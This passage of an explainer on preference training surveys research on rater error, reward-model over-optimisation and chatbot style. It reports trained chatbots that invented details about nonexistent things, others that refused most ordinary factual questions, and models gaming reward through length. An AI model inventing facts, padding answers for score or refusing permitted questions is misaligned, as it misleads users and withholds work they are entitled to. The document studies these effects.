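Here eₖ records whether the text contains error k, and wₖ is the number of points subtracted for that error. Their method, lasso regression, sets a weight to zero if the error adds too little to the prediction. Six of the ten weights stayed above zero. Refusing a reasonable request lowered a reply's score the most. Factual errors and misrepresenting information in the request lowered it much less. Harmful content and bad grammar had weights of zero, but they occurred in under 1% of the texts, so the experiment provides little evidence about them.

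The low weight for factual errors could mean that people noticed false statements and didn't mind them, or that they didn't notice them. The second explanation seems more likely, because the people who marked errors agreed less about factual errors than about refusals, which are obvious to anyone who reads the reply. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.64 for factual errors and 0.94 for refusals. This disagreement also makes the marks for factual errors less reliable, which tends to shrink their weight in a regression, so a factual error that people notice may count against a reply somewhat more than the estimate suggests.

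Workers' impressions of a reply's overall quality also influenced whether they marked errors in it. To check attention, the researchers sometimes showed a reply that a model had written for a different request. Workers rated these replies lower more than 97% of the time, so they were reading them. But they also marked them as factually wrong more often, even though the instructions had asked them to judge the facts regardless of the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form a quick opinion of a reply and then find errors to match it.

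Oddly, workers marked factual errors in 8.3% of the human-written texts, a higher rate than for any of the four models. Product pages and how-to guides may really contain that many mistakes, or the models' polished prose may have made workers less suspicious.

### Cautious and assertive versions

In their second experiment, Hosking and colleagues changed the tone directly. Before each request, they added a hidden instruction telling the model either to sound uncertain, as if the topic were unfamiliar, or to be authoritative and persuasive. In other versions, they told it to use simple or complex language. Most of the models came from the first experiment, but they added Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta had trained with RLHF. The models produced 1,500 replies, and three separate groups of crowdworkers rated their quality, errors and style.

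Since a change of tone might also affect how many errors a model makes, the researchers carefully checked 300 of the replies themselves. The table shows the share of replies in which each side found a factual error, excluding refusals.

| Version | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers thought the assertive replies were the most accurate, but the researchers found they were the least accurate. Crowdworkers were more suspicious of the cautious replies, even though these were often shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong.

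The pattern was similar when a reply misrepresented the article it summarised, an error that can be found without a search engine because the article is in the request. Crowdworkers found such errors in 2.6% of the assertive replies, while the researchers found them in 19.3%. For the cautious replies, the figures were 8.5% and 14.6%. The effort of looking things up therefore can't be the whole explanation. Comparing a summary with a long article also takes effort, and crowdworkers seem less likely to do it when the reply sounds confident.

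The researchers' column is based on at most about 60 replies per version, since 300 were divided among five. The percentages fit 6 errors in 48 cautious replies, 12 in 59 ordinary ones and 14 in 57 assertive ones, so judging a handful of replies differently would change how those rows compare. The researchers also knew what they were testing, and they describe their marks as a useful estimate, not a strictly unbiased standard. Neither problem easily explains a gap as large as the one between 2.2% and 24.6%.

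Part of that gap may come from how Hosking and colleagues combined the crowdworkers' marks. In the first experiment, which the second resembled, they took the majority view of four people, so an error that only one person noticed counted as no error. If each worker had independently spotted a given error three times in ten, the combined mark would have included it only about two times in ten. Individual crowdworkers were therefore probably better at finding errors than the table suggests. A developer who combines several people's opinions to reduce noise can also lose the opinion of the only person who checked the answer.

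Replies rated as more assertive also tended to get higher quality scores (a correlation of 0.68), as did more complex replies (0.53). Hosking and colleagues point out that it is unclear which causes which, since good replies may simply seem more assertive. The wording of the question makes this more likely, because workers rated how "assertive and persuasive" a reply was, and people naturally find good answers more persuasive. The replies with hidden instructions are better evidence because the researchers set their tone. The cautious versions received the lowest quality scores, and the assertive ones scored slightly above the ordinary versions. But the cautious instruction also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, which may explain some of the low scores, since people have good reasons to dislike refusals.

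The evidence on whether training on such scores makes a model more assertive is preliminary. At a given level of quality, crowdworkers rated Llama 2 as more assertive than Command 52B, a model from Cohere, where two of the three researchers worked. Cohere had fine-tuned Command on preference scores but, unlike Meta, had not used reinforcement learning. Llama 2's tone also changed more on request. Asked how to make sloe gin, it ordinarily warned that the drink might be illegal or toxic and suggested alternatives. When instructed to be assertive, it called sloe gin a classic, delicious drink and began listing ingredients. The two models also differ in size, pretraining and other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of RLHF. It does show that a model can get high quality scores without being as assertive as Llama 2.

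The crowdworkers in this study were native English speakers recruited through Prolific, and the models date from 2023. Newer models make different errors, and professional trainers get longer instructions and more practice. Raters can also take features other than confidence as signs of accuracy. Hosking and colleagues' raters preferred longer replies until the replies became repetitive, and other researchers have reported that raters prefer replies that agree with the user.

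### Judgements that change from one day to the next

Hosking and colleagues asked what people's view of a reply's quality depends on, assuming that they have one. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question whether people always have one. They draw on research into opinion surveys, where people asked the same political question months apart often give unrelated answers. Some have no opinion and answer out of politeness, while others form an opinion on the spot from whatever comes to mind.

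Ghafouri and colleagues looked for this in two public AI training datasets, using cases where one person had rated very similar items more than once on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, where people scored chatbot replies, 19.9% of these pairs of ratings differed by at least 15 points. In PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful prompts were, 35.7% did. One PRISM participant scored the same chatbot reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. A PluriHarms participant gave a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls a harm score of 100 and a reworded version a score of 0.

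The researchers also examined 44 cases in which a PRISM participant gave different scores to identical replies. They attributed 25 to the participant having no real preference and 14 to a preference made up on the spot. Because they selected these cases for their inconsistency, the proportions don't measure how common either problem is among ratings in general.

When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the less consistent raters from PluriHarms, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. The less consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average, so including them made the combined verdict more permissive. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign that inconsistency isn't random noise that averages out. But some of the link between consistency and higher harm scores may come from the scale, because a person who rates nearly every prompt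 close to 100 has little room to contradict herself.

These findings apply only partly to accuracy. The 18.6% figure concerns how harmful a user's prompt is, a value judgement on which reasonable people differ, but trainers' opinions don't affect whether a date is correct. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that when one reply is clearly better, trainers' choices probably reflect stable preferences. They haven't tested whether removing inconsistent raters produces a better reward model. They found that inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks, which is their answer to the possible objection that some raters were tired or careless.

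Trainers can interpret a criterion such as "helpful" differently. One may take it to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical. Asking the same trainer twice won't reveal the difference, because each may apply her own meaning consistently. A reward model trained on all three trainers' rankings learns a blend of these meanings. If two replies are equally friendly and only one is correct, a trainer who reads "helpful" as "supportive" has little reason to prefer the correct one.

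### Whether better raters would solve it

Hosking and colleagues suggest that a selected group of trained and motivated raters would avoid some of these problems. Their data offer some support, since they found nearly five times as many factual errors in the ordinary replies as the crowdworkers did. But they were three specialists examining replies for their own study, and a developer who needs hundreds of thousands of comparisons can't easily hire raters who check that carefully.

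The crowdworkers had decent pay and a reminder to check, but these weren't enough on their own. They may have lacked time, and a higher hourly rate doesn't give them more time if the company also expects a certain number of tasks per hour. The Spinoff's writer had postgraduate qualifications and started on a good rate, and her employer still wanted her to work faster.

Asking about errors before asking for an overall score seems to help a little. In Hosking and colleagues' data, people who had searched a reply for errors gave quality scores that matched those errors more closely than the scores of people who hadn't. This fits the practice of companies that have trainers rate accuracy separately. InstructGPT's trainers, for example, answered a question about hallucinations. Separate ratings improve the training signal only if trainers find the errors and the developer uses either those ratings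 or the overall score given after them.

Specialists can check an answer with less work because they already know many of the facts. A lawyer notices an invented precedent that a generalist would have to search for. A rubric can reduce the work further. If a historian writes down once that a good answer must date the first moon landing to July 1969, everyone who grades an answer afterwards, including an AI model, only has to compare two dates. An answer with the wrong year then doesn't get the point, however confident it sounds. But the rubric covers only what the historian thought of in advance. If a reply gives the right date and then invents a quotation from Neil Armstrong, a grader who follows the rubric may give it full marks.

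There is little direct evidence that specialists produce more accurate models. Mercor's figures cover how many people it hires and what it pays them. They don't show how many false statements a $150-an-hour finance expert catches that a $17-an-hour generalist would miss. That probably depends on the type of error. Outlier's journalists check figures and names, so they would probably catch a moon landing dated to 1968. They might miss a fluent but mistaken explanation of why the spacecraft needed two separate engines, because it contains no figure or name to look up.

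## How the reward model and optimisation enlarge small preferences

InstructGPT's trainers disagreed on more than a quarter of comparisons, but a chatbot trained on rankings like theirs can end up doing what the majority preferred almost every time. Much of this follows from two formulas, one that turns comparisons into scores and one that determines how far training moves the chatbot towards high-scoring replies.

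### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank items from paired comparisons. For two replies A and B with scores r_A and r_B, the formula is

P(a trainer prefers A to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here exp(r) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power r, and σ(z) is 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Equal scores give a probability of 50%. The probability depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change it, and developers can choose which score counts as zero. Ouyang and colleagues set the average score of their trainers' demonstrations to zero.

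Solving for the gap gives the logarithm of the odds, log(P/(1 − P)). A 60% preference has odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5, so the gap is 0.405. A 75% preference gives a gap of 1.10, and a 99% preference gives 4.60.

The reward model starts as a copy of the chatbot after SFT, with its final layer replaced by one that produces a single number. For each comparison, the training program computes the loss, −log σ(r_w − r_l), where r_w is the score of the reply the trainer chose and r_l the score of the other, and adjusts the model to reduce it. If trainers choose A over B in 60 of 100 comparisons, the average loss is lowest when A scores about 0.405 higher than B. Developers rarely collect 100 judgements of the same pair, so the reward model has to estimate the 60% from many similar pairs, each of which one trainer may have ranked once.

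A reward model predicts a trainer's choices about as well as another trainer would. Ouyang and colleagues divided their trainers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted the choices of trainers in those four groups 72.4% of the time, and of those in the remaining group 69.6% of the time.

### The penalty for moving away

The objective in reinforcement learning combines the reward model's score with the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write it as

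maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

- x is the user's message and y is a reply.
- r(x, y) is the reward model's score.
- π(y | x) is the probability that the chatbot in training gives to the reply.
- π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the starting model gives to it. The starting model is normally the one produced by SFT.
- E is the average over messages and over the replies that the chatbot in training writes.
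- KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) over those same replies. It is zero if the two models are identical.
- β is a positive number, chosen by the developer, that sets the weight of the penalty.

If training makes a reply 100 times more probable, that reply contributes log 100, or 4.6, to the average. With β = 0.1, this subtracts 0.46 points from the reward, slightly more than the reward gap between two replies when 60% of trainers prefer one and 40% prefer the other.

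Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on replies similar to those it learned from, and without the penalty the chatbot could settle on a single high-scoring answer. For InstructGPT, OpenAI also mixed in some training on pretraining text, because reinforcement learning had lowered the model's performance on public language tests.

The objective has an exact solution:

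π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Training should multiply each reply's starting probability by exp(reward/β). Z(x) is the sum of these products over all possible replies to the message, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. At the optimum, a reply's reward minus β times the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its starting probability must be equal for all replies. If this quantity were larger for one reply than for another, moving a little probability from the second to the first would improve the objective. Rearranging this condition gives the formula.

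A smaller β makes the multiplier more extreme. With no penalty, the optimal model always gives the highest-scoring reply (*From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, 2026).

### How 60% becomes 98%

Suppose a user asks when people first landed on the Moon. One reply states flatly that it was in 1968, and another says it was probably 1969. Suppose also that the starting model writes each reply half the time, and that trainers prefer the assertive wrong reply 60% of the time, which is plausible given how Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers scored assertive replies.

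Dividing the solution for one reply by the solution for the other removes Z(x) and leaves

final odds = starting odds × (odds of the trainers' preference)^(1/β)

The starting odds are 1 and the preference odds are 1.5. With β = 1, the final odds are 1.5 and the chatbot gives the wrong reply 60% of the time, as often as trainers preferred it. With β = 0.1, the final odds are 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58, and the chatbot gives the wrong reply 98% of the time. The table shows how often the chatbot writes the preferred reply for other values.

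| Trainers who prefer the reply | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 52% | 54% | 60% | 69% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 88% | 98% |
| 75% | 75% | 90% | 99.6% | over 99.9% |

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) derives the same rule for two outcomes and concludes that RLHF greatly over-represents the majority's preference when people disagree. It gives the choice between two synonyms as an example of variation worth keeping. Trainers may barely prefer one synonym, but the top row of the table shows that even a 52% preference can noticeably change which one the chatbot uses.

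The same arithmetic applies to correct replies. If trainers prefer the correct reply 60% of the time, the chatbot gives it 98% of the time with β = 0.1. Trainers who are right only slightly more often than not could in principle produce a chatbot that is nearly always right, at least on questions where their errors don't all lean the same way.

The example assumes that the reward model has learned the gap exactly, that training reaches the optimum, and that the starting model is evenly divided between only two replies. The last assumption matters a lot. If the wrong reply starts at 5%, it ends at 75% instead of 98%, and if it starts at 1%, it ends at 37%. Similarly, according to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), amplification almost disappears when the starting model is already confident of its answer. A model that learned the date of the moon landing thoroughly in pretraining therefore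 has some protection against trainers who get it wrong.

When there are many possible replies, training can increase errors even if correct replies score higher on average. Suppose every correct reply scores 1, while three quarters of the wrong replies score 0 and the rest, which are unusually persuasive, score 2. Wrong replies then average only 0.5. If the starting model is wrong half the time, training with β = 1 reduces that to 49%, but training with β = 0.5 raises it to 66%, because the exponential gives so much weight to the few persuasive replies. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* therefore requires correct replies to score higher both on average and in the upper tail before it predicts that training won't amplify the error.

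### Reply length

Length is a convenient trait for testing this account because a program can measure it. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained models based on LLaMA 7B with three sets of comparisons. In WebGPT, where people judged long answers to questions, they preferred the longer answer 55.7% of the time. In Stack, which infers preferences from upvotes on a technical forum, the longer answer was preferred 59.6% of the time. In RLCD, where a model wrote deliberately better and worse replies, the longer reply was the preferred one in 63.1% of comparisons.

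Even the weak WebGPT preference was enough to lengthen the chatbot's answers considerably, from an average of 100 tokens after SFT to 230 after reinforcement learning. The researchers used β = 0.04, and at that value the two-reply formula turns a 55.7% preference into one of more than 99%. Real answers come in many lengths, so the formula can't predict the 230-token average, but it does show that a weak preference can have a large effect.

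Part of the enlargement happened in the reward model, before reinforcement learning began. Among several answers to the same question, the WebGPT reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length, even though people had chosen the longer answer only 56% of the time. Singhal and colleagues found that, throughout training, reward models gave the two answers in most comparisons nearly equal scores. Their confident predictions mostly favoured the longer answer, including when people had chosen the shorter one. The WebGPT reward model had apparently learned to favour length because it was an easy pattern to learn. It predicted people's choices correctly 61.5% of the time, only about six points better than always picking the longer answer.

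Singhal and colleagues measured how much of the reward gain came from length by sorting answers into groups 20 tokens wide and comparing scores within each group before and after reinforcement learning. On WebGPT, the average score rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 among answers of similar length, so length accounted for 98% of the gain. The share was 73% on RLCD and 47% on Stack, where answers were already close to the maximum length. The researchers summarise the WebGPT and RLCD results as 70–90%. That range is probably safer than 98%, because the WebGPT answers had grown so much that few fell into the same length groups as the old ones. In a run with a stronger penalty, where the lengths overlapped more, length accounted for 85%.

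They also replaced the reward model with a formula that gave the highest score to answers of a target length and ignored their content. On WebGPT, simulated judges built from OpenAI models preferred the resulting chatbot to the SFT model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the chatbot trained on the real reward model. On the other two datasets, the length formula did one percentage point better than the reward model. The experiment shows how little the reward model added on this test, but it doesn't show that longer answers are better, because the judges may favour length.

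Some of the added length may still have been useful. On WebGPT, choosing the longest of eight SFT answers produced longer text than training with the length formula, but the judges didn't prefer it to an ordinary SFT answer. The length formula also worked less well on WebGPT and RLCD without the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty discouraged repetitive padding, which made adding detail the easiest way to reach the target length.

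On Stack, the researchers balanced the comparisons so that longer and shorter answers won equally often. Reinforcement learning then made the answers shorter than the SFT model's, and the judges preferred them to answers from standard training 57% of the time. When the WebGPT comparisons were balanced the same way, the reward model was right 52.6% of the time, barely better than guessing, so it had learned very little about why people preferred one answer to another once length no longer helped.

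### When the score rises and quality doesn't

In the 60% example, the reward model reproduces the trainers' preference perfectly. Real reward models also make errors, and these matter more the harder a developer trains the chatbot on the models' scores. Researchers use the term over-optimisation for training that keeps raising the score while real quality stalls or falls.

Tracing this with human judges would require a very large number of judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the judges with the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, which served as the "gold" standard. They had it label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000 of them. They then trained a chatbot on a proxy's scores and used the gold model to score its replies.

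The gold score rose at first, levelled off and then fell, while the proxy score continued to rise. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score during reinforcement learning closely followed

gain in gold score = d · (a − b · log d)

where a and b are constants fitted to the experiment. The gain peaks when log d = a/b − 1. If the formula continues to hold beyond that point, the gain has disappeared entirely by the time d is about 2.7 times as large. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so training could go further before the gold score fell. More comparisons helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did little better than chance.

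Random error in the proxy can explain only part of this. Suppose that a reply's proxy score is its true quality plus an independent error, and that quality and error vary equally. A reply that scores two points above average can then be expected to be only one point above average in quality, because half of its advantage is error. Such error slows the improvement but never reverses it. Gao and colleagues conclude that a fall in the gold score requires something else, such as a proxy that misjudges replies unlike those it was trained on.

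In their experiments, the penalty had about the same effect as stopping training earlier. It did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting model, although they warn that this may depend on their training settings.

The gold model had learned from InstructGPT's trainers. If those trainers preferred confident errors, the gold model's score would rise as the chatbot made more of them, and this would count as an improvement in the experiment. Over-optimisation in this sense means failing to give trainers what they prefer, so avoiding it wouldn't stop a chatbot from learning the trainers' mistakes.

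Two papers from 2026 examine how much the amount of feedback matters. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the largest KL divergence the developer allows. A developer with few comparisons should therefore stop close to the starting model. Collecting more comparisons helps slowly: ignoring constants, going from 30,000 to 300,000 raises the achievable gain by about 11%.

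In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen and Llama chatbots on proxy reward models of similar size, and used two larger reward models as the gold standard to measure how much of the rise in score was real. After 600 steps, between 41% and 66% of the rise in proxy score had no matching rise in gold score, depending on the combination of chatbot and proxy. The gold score levelled off but hardly fell, which the researchers attribute to the penalty.

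Those percentages partly reflect how little data the proxies had. The Qwen proxy in these runs was trained on only 3,000 comparisons. In a separate test, where the researchers picked the highest-scoring of 64 replies, the unmatched share averaged 42% for proxies with 5,000 comparisons and 17% for those with 80,000. A company with far more feedback would probably see a smaller unmatched share, though the models tested had only 1 to 2 billion parameters and the labels didn't come from people.

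Wang and colleagues also tested fairly directly whether training enlarges the traits that earn a higher score. They asked the chatbots about 300 studies, laws, towns and other things that don't exist. The Qwen proxy scored invented details well above an honest admission of uncertainty, and the two chatbots trained on it invented details in 97% and 100% of cases, up from 83% and 95%. The Llama proxy didn't consistently score invention higher, but it did give higher scores to replies that displayed diligence. Chatbots trained on it invented details in only 17% and 30% of cases, but they also stopped answering many ordinary factual questions, typically explaining how to look up the answer instead. One left 67% unanswered and the other 98%. Neither proxy scored replies much higher or lower for adopting a user's wrong suggestion, and the chatbots' tendency to do so hardly changed. This fits the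 formula, in which training doesn't change a trait that earns no extra reward.

Both proxies had learned from the same pool of comparisons, so the labels alone can't explain why one rewarded invention and the other didn't. Replies from one of the chatbots also grew from 218 to 847 tokens, even though the gold models had preferred the shorter reply in 55.6% of pairs. The researchers associate 14% to 30% of the unmatched reward with length. A reward model can evidently introduce a preference that its labels didn't contain, which reinforcement learning then enlarges too.

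### Traits that occur together

Much of the same team then asked whether a developer could predict such changes before training. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, start from a consequence of the exp(reward/β) solution. If a developer edits the reward model so that each reply's score changes by a small amount Δr, the average level of any trait f changes by about

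κ · Cov(f, Δr)

Here f might be the number of headers in a reply. Cov is the covariance across replies to the same message, which is positive if replies with more headers are the ones whose scores rose. The constant κ reflects how far training moves the chatbot and equals 1/β if training reaches the exact solution.

The researchers made eight versions of a reward model that gave more or less credit for headers and bold text, list markers, closing summaries and lists of resources. They fixed their forecasts before training six chatbots on each version. With two versions, replies ran towards the maximum length, so the researchers excluded those versions under a rule set in advance. For the other six, they could make a consistent forecast for 20 of 24 changes in these traits, and all 20 went in the predicted direction. The forecasts explained 82% of the size of the changes in headers, list markers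 and length.

A simpler forecast based only on the traits whose credit had changed explained 7% of the change in length, compared with 84% for the covariance. Longer replies tended to contain more headers, so a reward model that gave more credit for headers also raised the scores of long replies. Trainers can therefore encourage a trait they didn't mean to reward if it often appears in the same replies as one they like. If detailed, confident replies also contain more invented facts, a preference for detail could increase those inventions even if trainers dislike them.

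In the experiment, training enlarged the preference less than the exact solution predicts. With β = 0.005, κ should have been 200, but the fitted values after 200 steps were between 41 and 49. In longer runs the effect levelled off, still short of the prediction. The 98% in the moon-landing example is therefore better read as an upper limit for β = 0.1 than as a forecast. Because the experiment used a much smaller β, its training could still enlarge a preference more than in that example.

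Quality was harder to forecast. The researchers ranked the six versions by how far they expected the proxy score to exceed the gold score, and the ranking was almost correct over the first 30 steps. By step 200, the observed order had largely reversed. It didn't reverse with reward models trained on more data or from another model family, so the problem may be specific to certain kinds of edit.

### Training on comparisons directly

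Many developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues derived from the same solution. Rearranged, the solution expresses a reply's reward in terms of the chatbot's own probabilities:

r(x, y) = β · log(π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β · log Z(x)

A developer can't compute Z(x), which is a sum over every possible reply. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the gap between two replies' rewards, and Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that the training program can calculate for each comparison:

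loss = −log σ(β · log(π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)) − β · log(π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)))

Here y_w is the reply the trainer chose and y_l the one the trainer rejected. The program raises the probability of the chosen reply relative to the rejected one, and makes larger adjustments when the rejected reply currently has the higher probability. DPO takes less computation and is simpler to run than reinforcement learning because it trains on a stored set of comparisons, without the chatbot having to write new replies.

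In theory, DPO enlarges preferences by the same amount. If trainers prefer the assertive wrong reply 60% of the time, the loss is lowest when β times the change in that reply's log odds against the other reply equals 0.405. With β = 0.1, the log odds must rise by 4.05, which takes the wrong reply from 50% to 98%.

Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements as a stand-in for quality and found that Gao and colleagues' curve fitted the results of DPO and similar methods well. Smaller models relied more on length. Correcting for length didn't remove the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

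Open models whose developers publish each stage of training show a similar change in style. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang and colleagues compared successive versions of Tulu 3, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, which have 7 or 8 billion parameters. The use of formatting such as headers and lists rose by 15 to 24 percentage points between the SFT and DPO versions, then stayed level through the last stage, which rewarded answers that a program could check.

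## The conversational style that results and how much of it comes from human feedback

Chatbots from different companies share a recognisable writing style, and researchers can measure parts of it by counting words, types of clause, headers or pronouns. To find where a trait comes from, they compare versions of one model from successive stages of training. A trait already in the base model came from pretraining. If it first appears after SFT, it probably came from the demonstrations, and if it grows during RLHF or DPO, preferences are the more likely source. Few developers release every version, so many studies compare only the base model with the finished chatbot and can't separate the effects of SFT from those of training on preferences.

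### Grammar and vocabulary

Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) made this two-way comparison in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, using 12,000 English texts, from podcast transcripts to academic papers. They took two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each text, gave each model the first, and asked it to write 500 more words in the same style. The models were GPT-4o, a smaller version of it, and the base and chat versions of Meta's Llama 3 in two sizes. For the 8,290 texts where every model gave a usable answer, they used a program to compare 66 features of grammar and wording in the models' output with those in the second human passage.

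The chat models wrote dense sentences full of nouns. GPT-4o used present participial clauses 5.3 times as often as people did, for example in "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows". It used nominalisations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development") 2.1 times as often. The chat versions of Llama 3 showed the same tendency, while the Llama base models used these features at rates close to the human ones. Larger models were no closer to human writing than smaller ones.

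GPT-4o also used "tapestry" at 155 times the human rate, and the word appeared in 23% of its passages. It used "camaraderie" at 162 times the human rate, while the larger Llama chat model used it at 24 times the human rate. The base models showed no comparable pattern. The smaller one's most overused word was "Deborah", largely because it repeated the name 308 times in one passage.

The test suits a base model because pretraining teaches it to continue text. Continuing a television script is further from what a chat model usually does, but the chat model was explicitly asked to match the style and still didn't.

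Two other papers suggest that the style depends heavily on the particular training data. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) tracks habits that the open model Tülu 3 learned during SFT through the later stages of its training. DPO and the final reinforcement learning strengthened some habits and weakened others in ways the researchers couldn't predict, but generally didn't remove them. *Not X, but When* (2026) counts a Mandarin sentence pattern that Chinese readers associate with chatbots. Models accessed through companies' paid interfaces used it 2.38 to 8.68 times per 10,000 characters, compared with 0.942 in human writing. Ten of twelve open base, SFT and DPO versions used it less than 0.5 times per 10,000 characters, so a model can go through both SFT and DPO without picking up the habit.

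### Whether people prefer the overused words

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested whether human preferences could explain the vocabulary. They first looked for words that became more common between the base and chat versions of Llama 3.2, a small model that Meta had trained with DPO. Each version continued 9,853 medical abstracts written in 2020, before chatbots could have influenced them. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4 uses per million words and "underscore" from 4.3 to 124.9. The chat version used 814 words significantly more often than the base version did, and it used 813 of those more often than the human authors had.

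Some of the percentages look more dramatic than they are, because a rate of 0.6 per million means the base model used the word about once. "Radar" is also on the list, apparently because a few abstracts were about radar and only the chat version stayed on topic.

In the second step, people chose between abstracts. Juzek and Ward had the chat model write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts. From these they picked 30 pairs that were similar in content and length, but in which one abstract contained many of the words on their list and the other contained few. To approximate the people who do this work for AI companies, they recruited 400 people, 90% in Africa and the rest in Southeast Asia. Almost half failed attention checks, answered too fast or rated too few pairs. The rest made 4,039 choices and preferred the abstract with more of the listed words 52.4% of the time.

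That result is significant on a simple test, but the test treats the choices as independent even though each participant made up to 20. Juzek and Ward also fitted a model that allows for differences between participants and between pairs, and report that it confirms the preference. But the test they give for this compares 52.4% with zero instead of 50%. Their figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the preference is only one and a half standard errors above an even split, a gap that chance could easily produce. When the abstract with more listed words included "nuanced", the word that had risen most, people chose that abstract only 46.6% of the time.

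Even if the preference is real, it is probably too weak to explain the vocabulary on its own. By the two-reply formula with β = 0.1, a 52.4% preference multiplies the odds of the preferred abstract by 2.6, while "nuanced" became more than 80 times as common. The abstracts also differed in many words at once, so the average effect per word must be smaller. Some of the difference could come from a reward signal that exaggerates a weak preference, as happened with length, from repeated rounds of training, or from demonstrations. Juzek and Ward consider SFT an unlikely source because no earlier work had linked it to overused words, but comparing a base model with a finished chatbot can't rule it out.

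### "Delve" and African English

The best-known explanation for one of these words, "delve", is the trainers' dialect. In April 2024, the investor Paul Graham suggested that "delve" was a sign of bad writing, and Nigerian Twitter users objected, according to Willison's post on the dispute. Hern (2024), in *How cheap, outsourced labour in Africa is shaping AI English*, then connected the word to the trainers. AI companies hire workers in African countries where English is widely spoken and wages are low, and "delve" is more common in the formal English of some of those countries. The workers might therefore have rewarded a word that sounded normal to them.

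Juzek and Ward's experiment can't settle whether trainers' dialect explains the overused words. They removed every abstract containing "delve" because the word had become notorious, and they had no American or British group to compare with their African participants. In their earlier study, *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), they recruited 201 people in India, and text containing "delve" seemed to put them off. Juzek and Ward call the dialect explanation unsubstantiated. They also note that nearly all the overused words were already becoming more common before chatbots, and that trainers tend to be young, so age could matter as much as country.

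Chooi (2026), in *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*, used a more direct test. Scale AI closed its Remotasks platform to workers in Nigeria in March 2024, between Meta's releases of Llama 2 in July 2023 and Llama 3.1 in July 2024. Nigerian trainers could therefore have influenced the first model but probably not the second. Chooi counted pairs of neighbouring words in both models' answers and in samples of Nigerian and US English. The table shows how many pairs contained "delve".

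| Text | Pairs with "delve" | All pairs | Per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigerian English | 5 | 400,782 | 12 |
| US English | 22 | 7,004,385 | 3 |
| Llama 2, base | 1 | 256,597 | 4 |
| Llama 2, chat | 7 | 223,695 | 31 |
| Llama 3.1, base | 2 | 243,634 | 8 |
| Llama 3.1, chat | 12 | 243,718 | 49 |

The Nigerian sample contains "delve" about four times as often as the American one, but that ratio is based on five pairs. Training made the word more common in both models, and the model released after the Nigerian workers had lost access used it more than the other. Chooi considers the counts too small to support a conclusion, but they give no sign that the models' use of the word depends on Nigerian trainers.

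Post-training moved both Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 away from both Nigerian and US English. Chooi's broader claim, that it moved Llama 2 towards Nigerian English and Llama 3.1 away from it, is true only relative to US English. On a scale from 0 to 1, Llama 2's distance from Nigerian English grew from 0.6913 to 0.6946, and its distance from US English grew slightly more, from 0.7062 to 0.7128. The clearest stylistic difference is that Llama 2's chat version avoided contractions such as "it's", as formal Nigerian English does. The two samples of human English may also contain different kinds of writing, and Chooi infers from Meta's business ties with Scale AI that Nigerians worked on Llama 2. A proper test would need rankings of "delve" by trainers whose country is known, and nobody outside the companies has them.

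### First-person and social language

Chatbots write impersonally in some settings and chattily in others. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that essays written with a chatbot contained half as many pronouns as essays people wrote themselves, and fewer arguments from personal experience. In conversation, though, a chatbot may begin with "I'd be happy to help!", which developers often assume users like.

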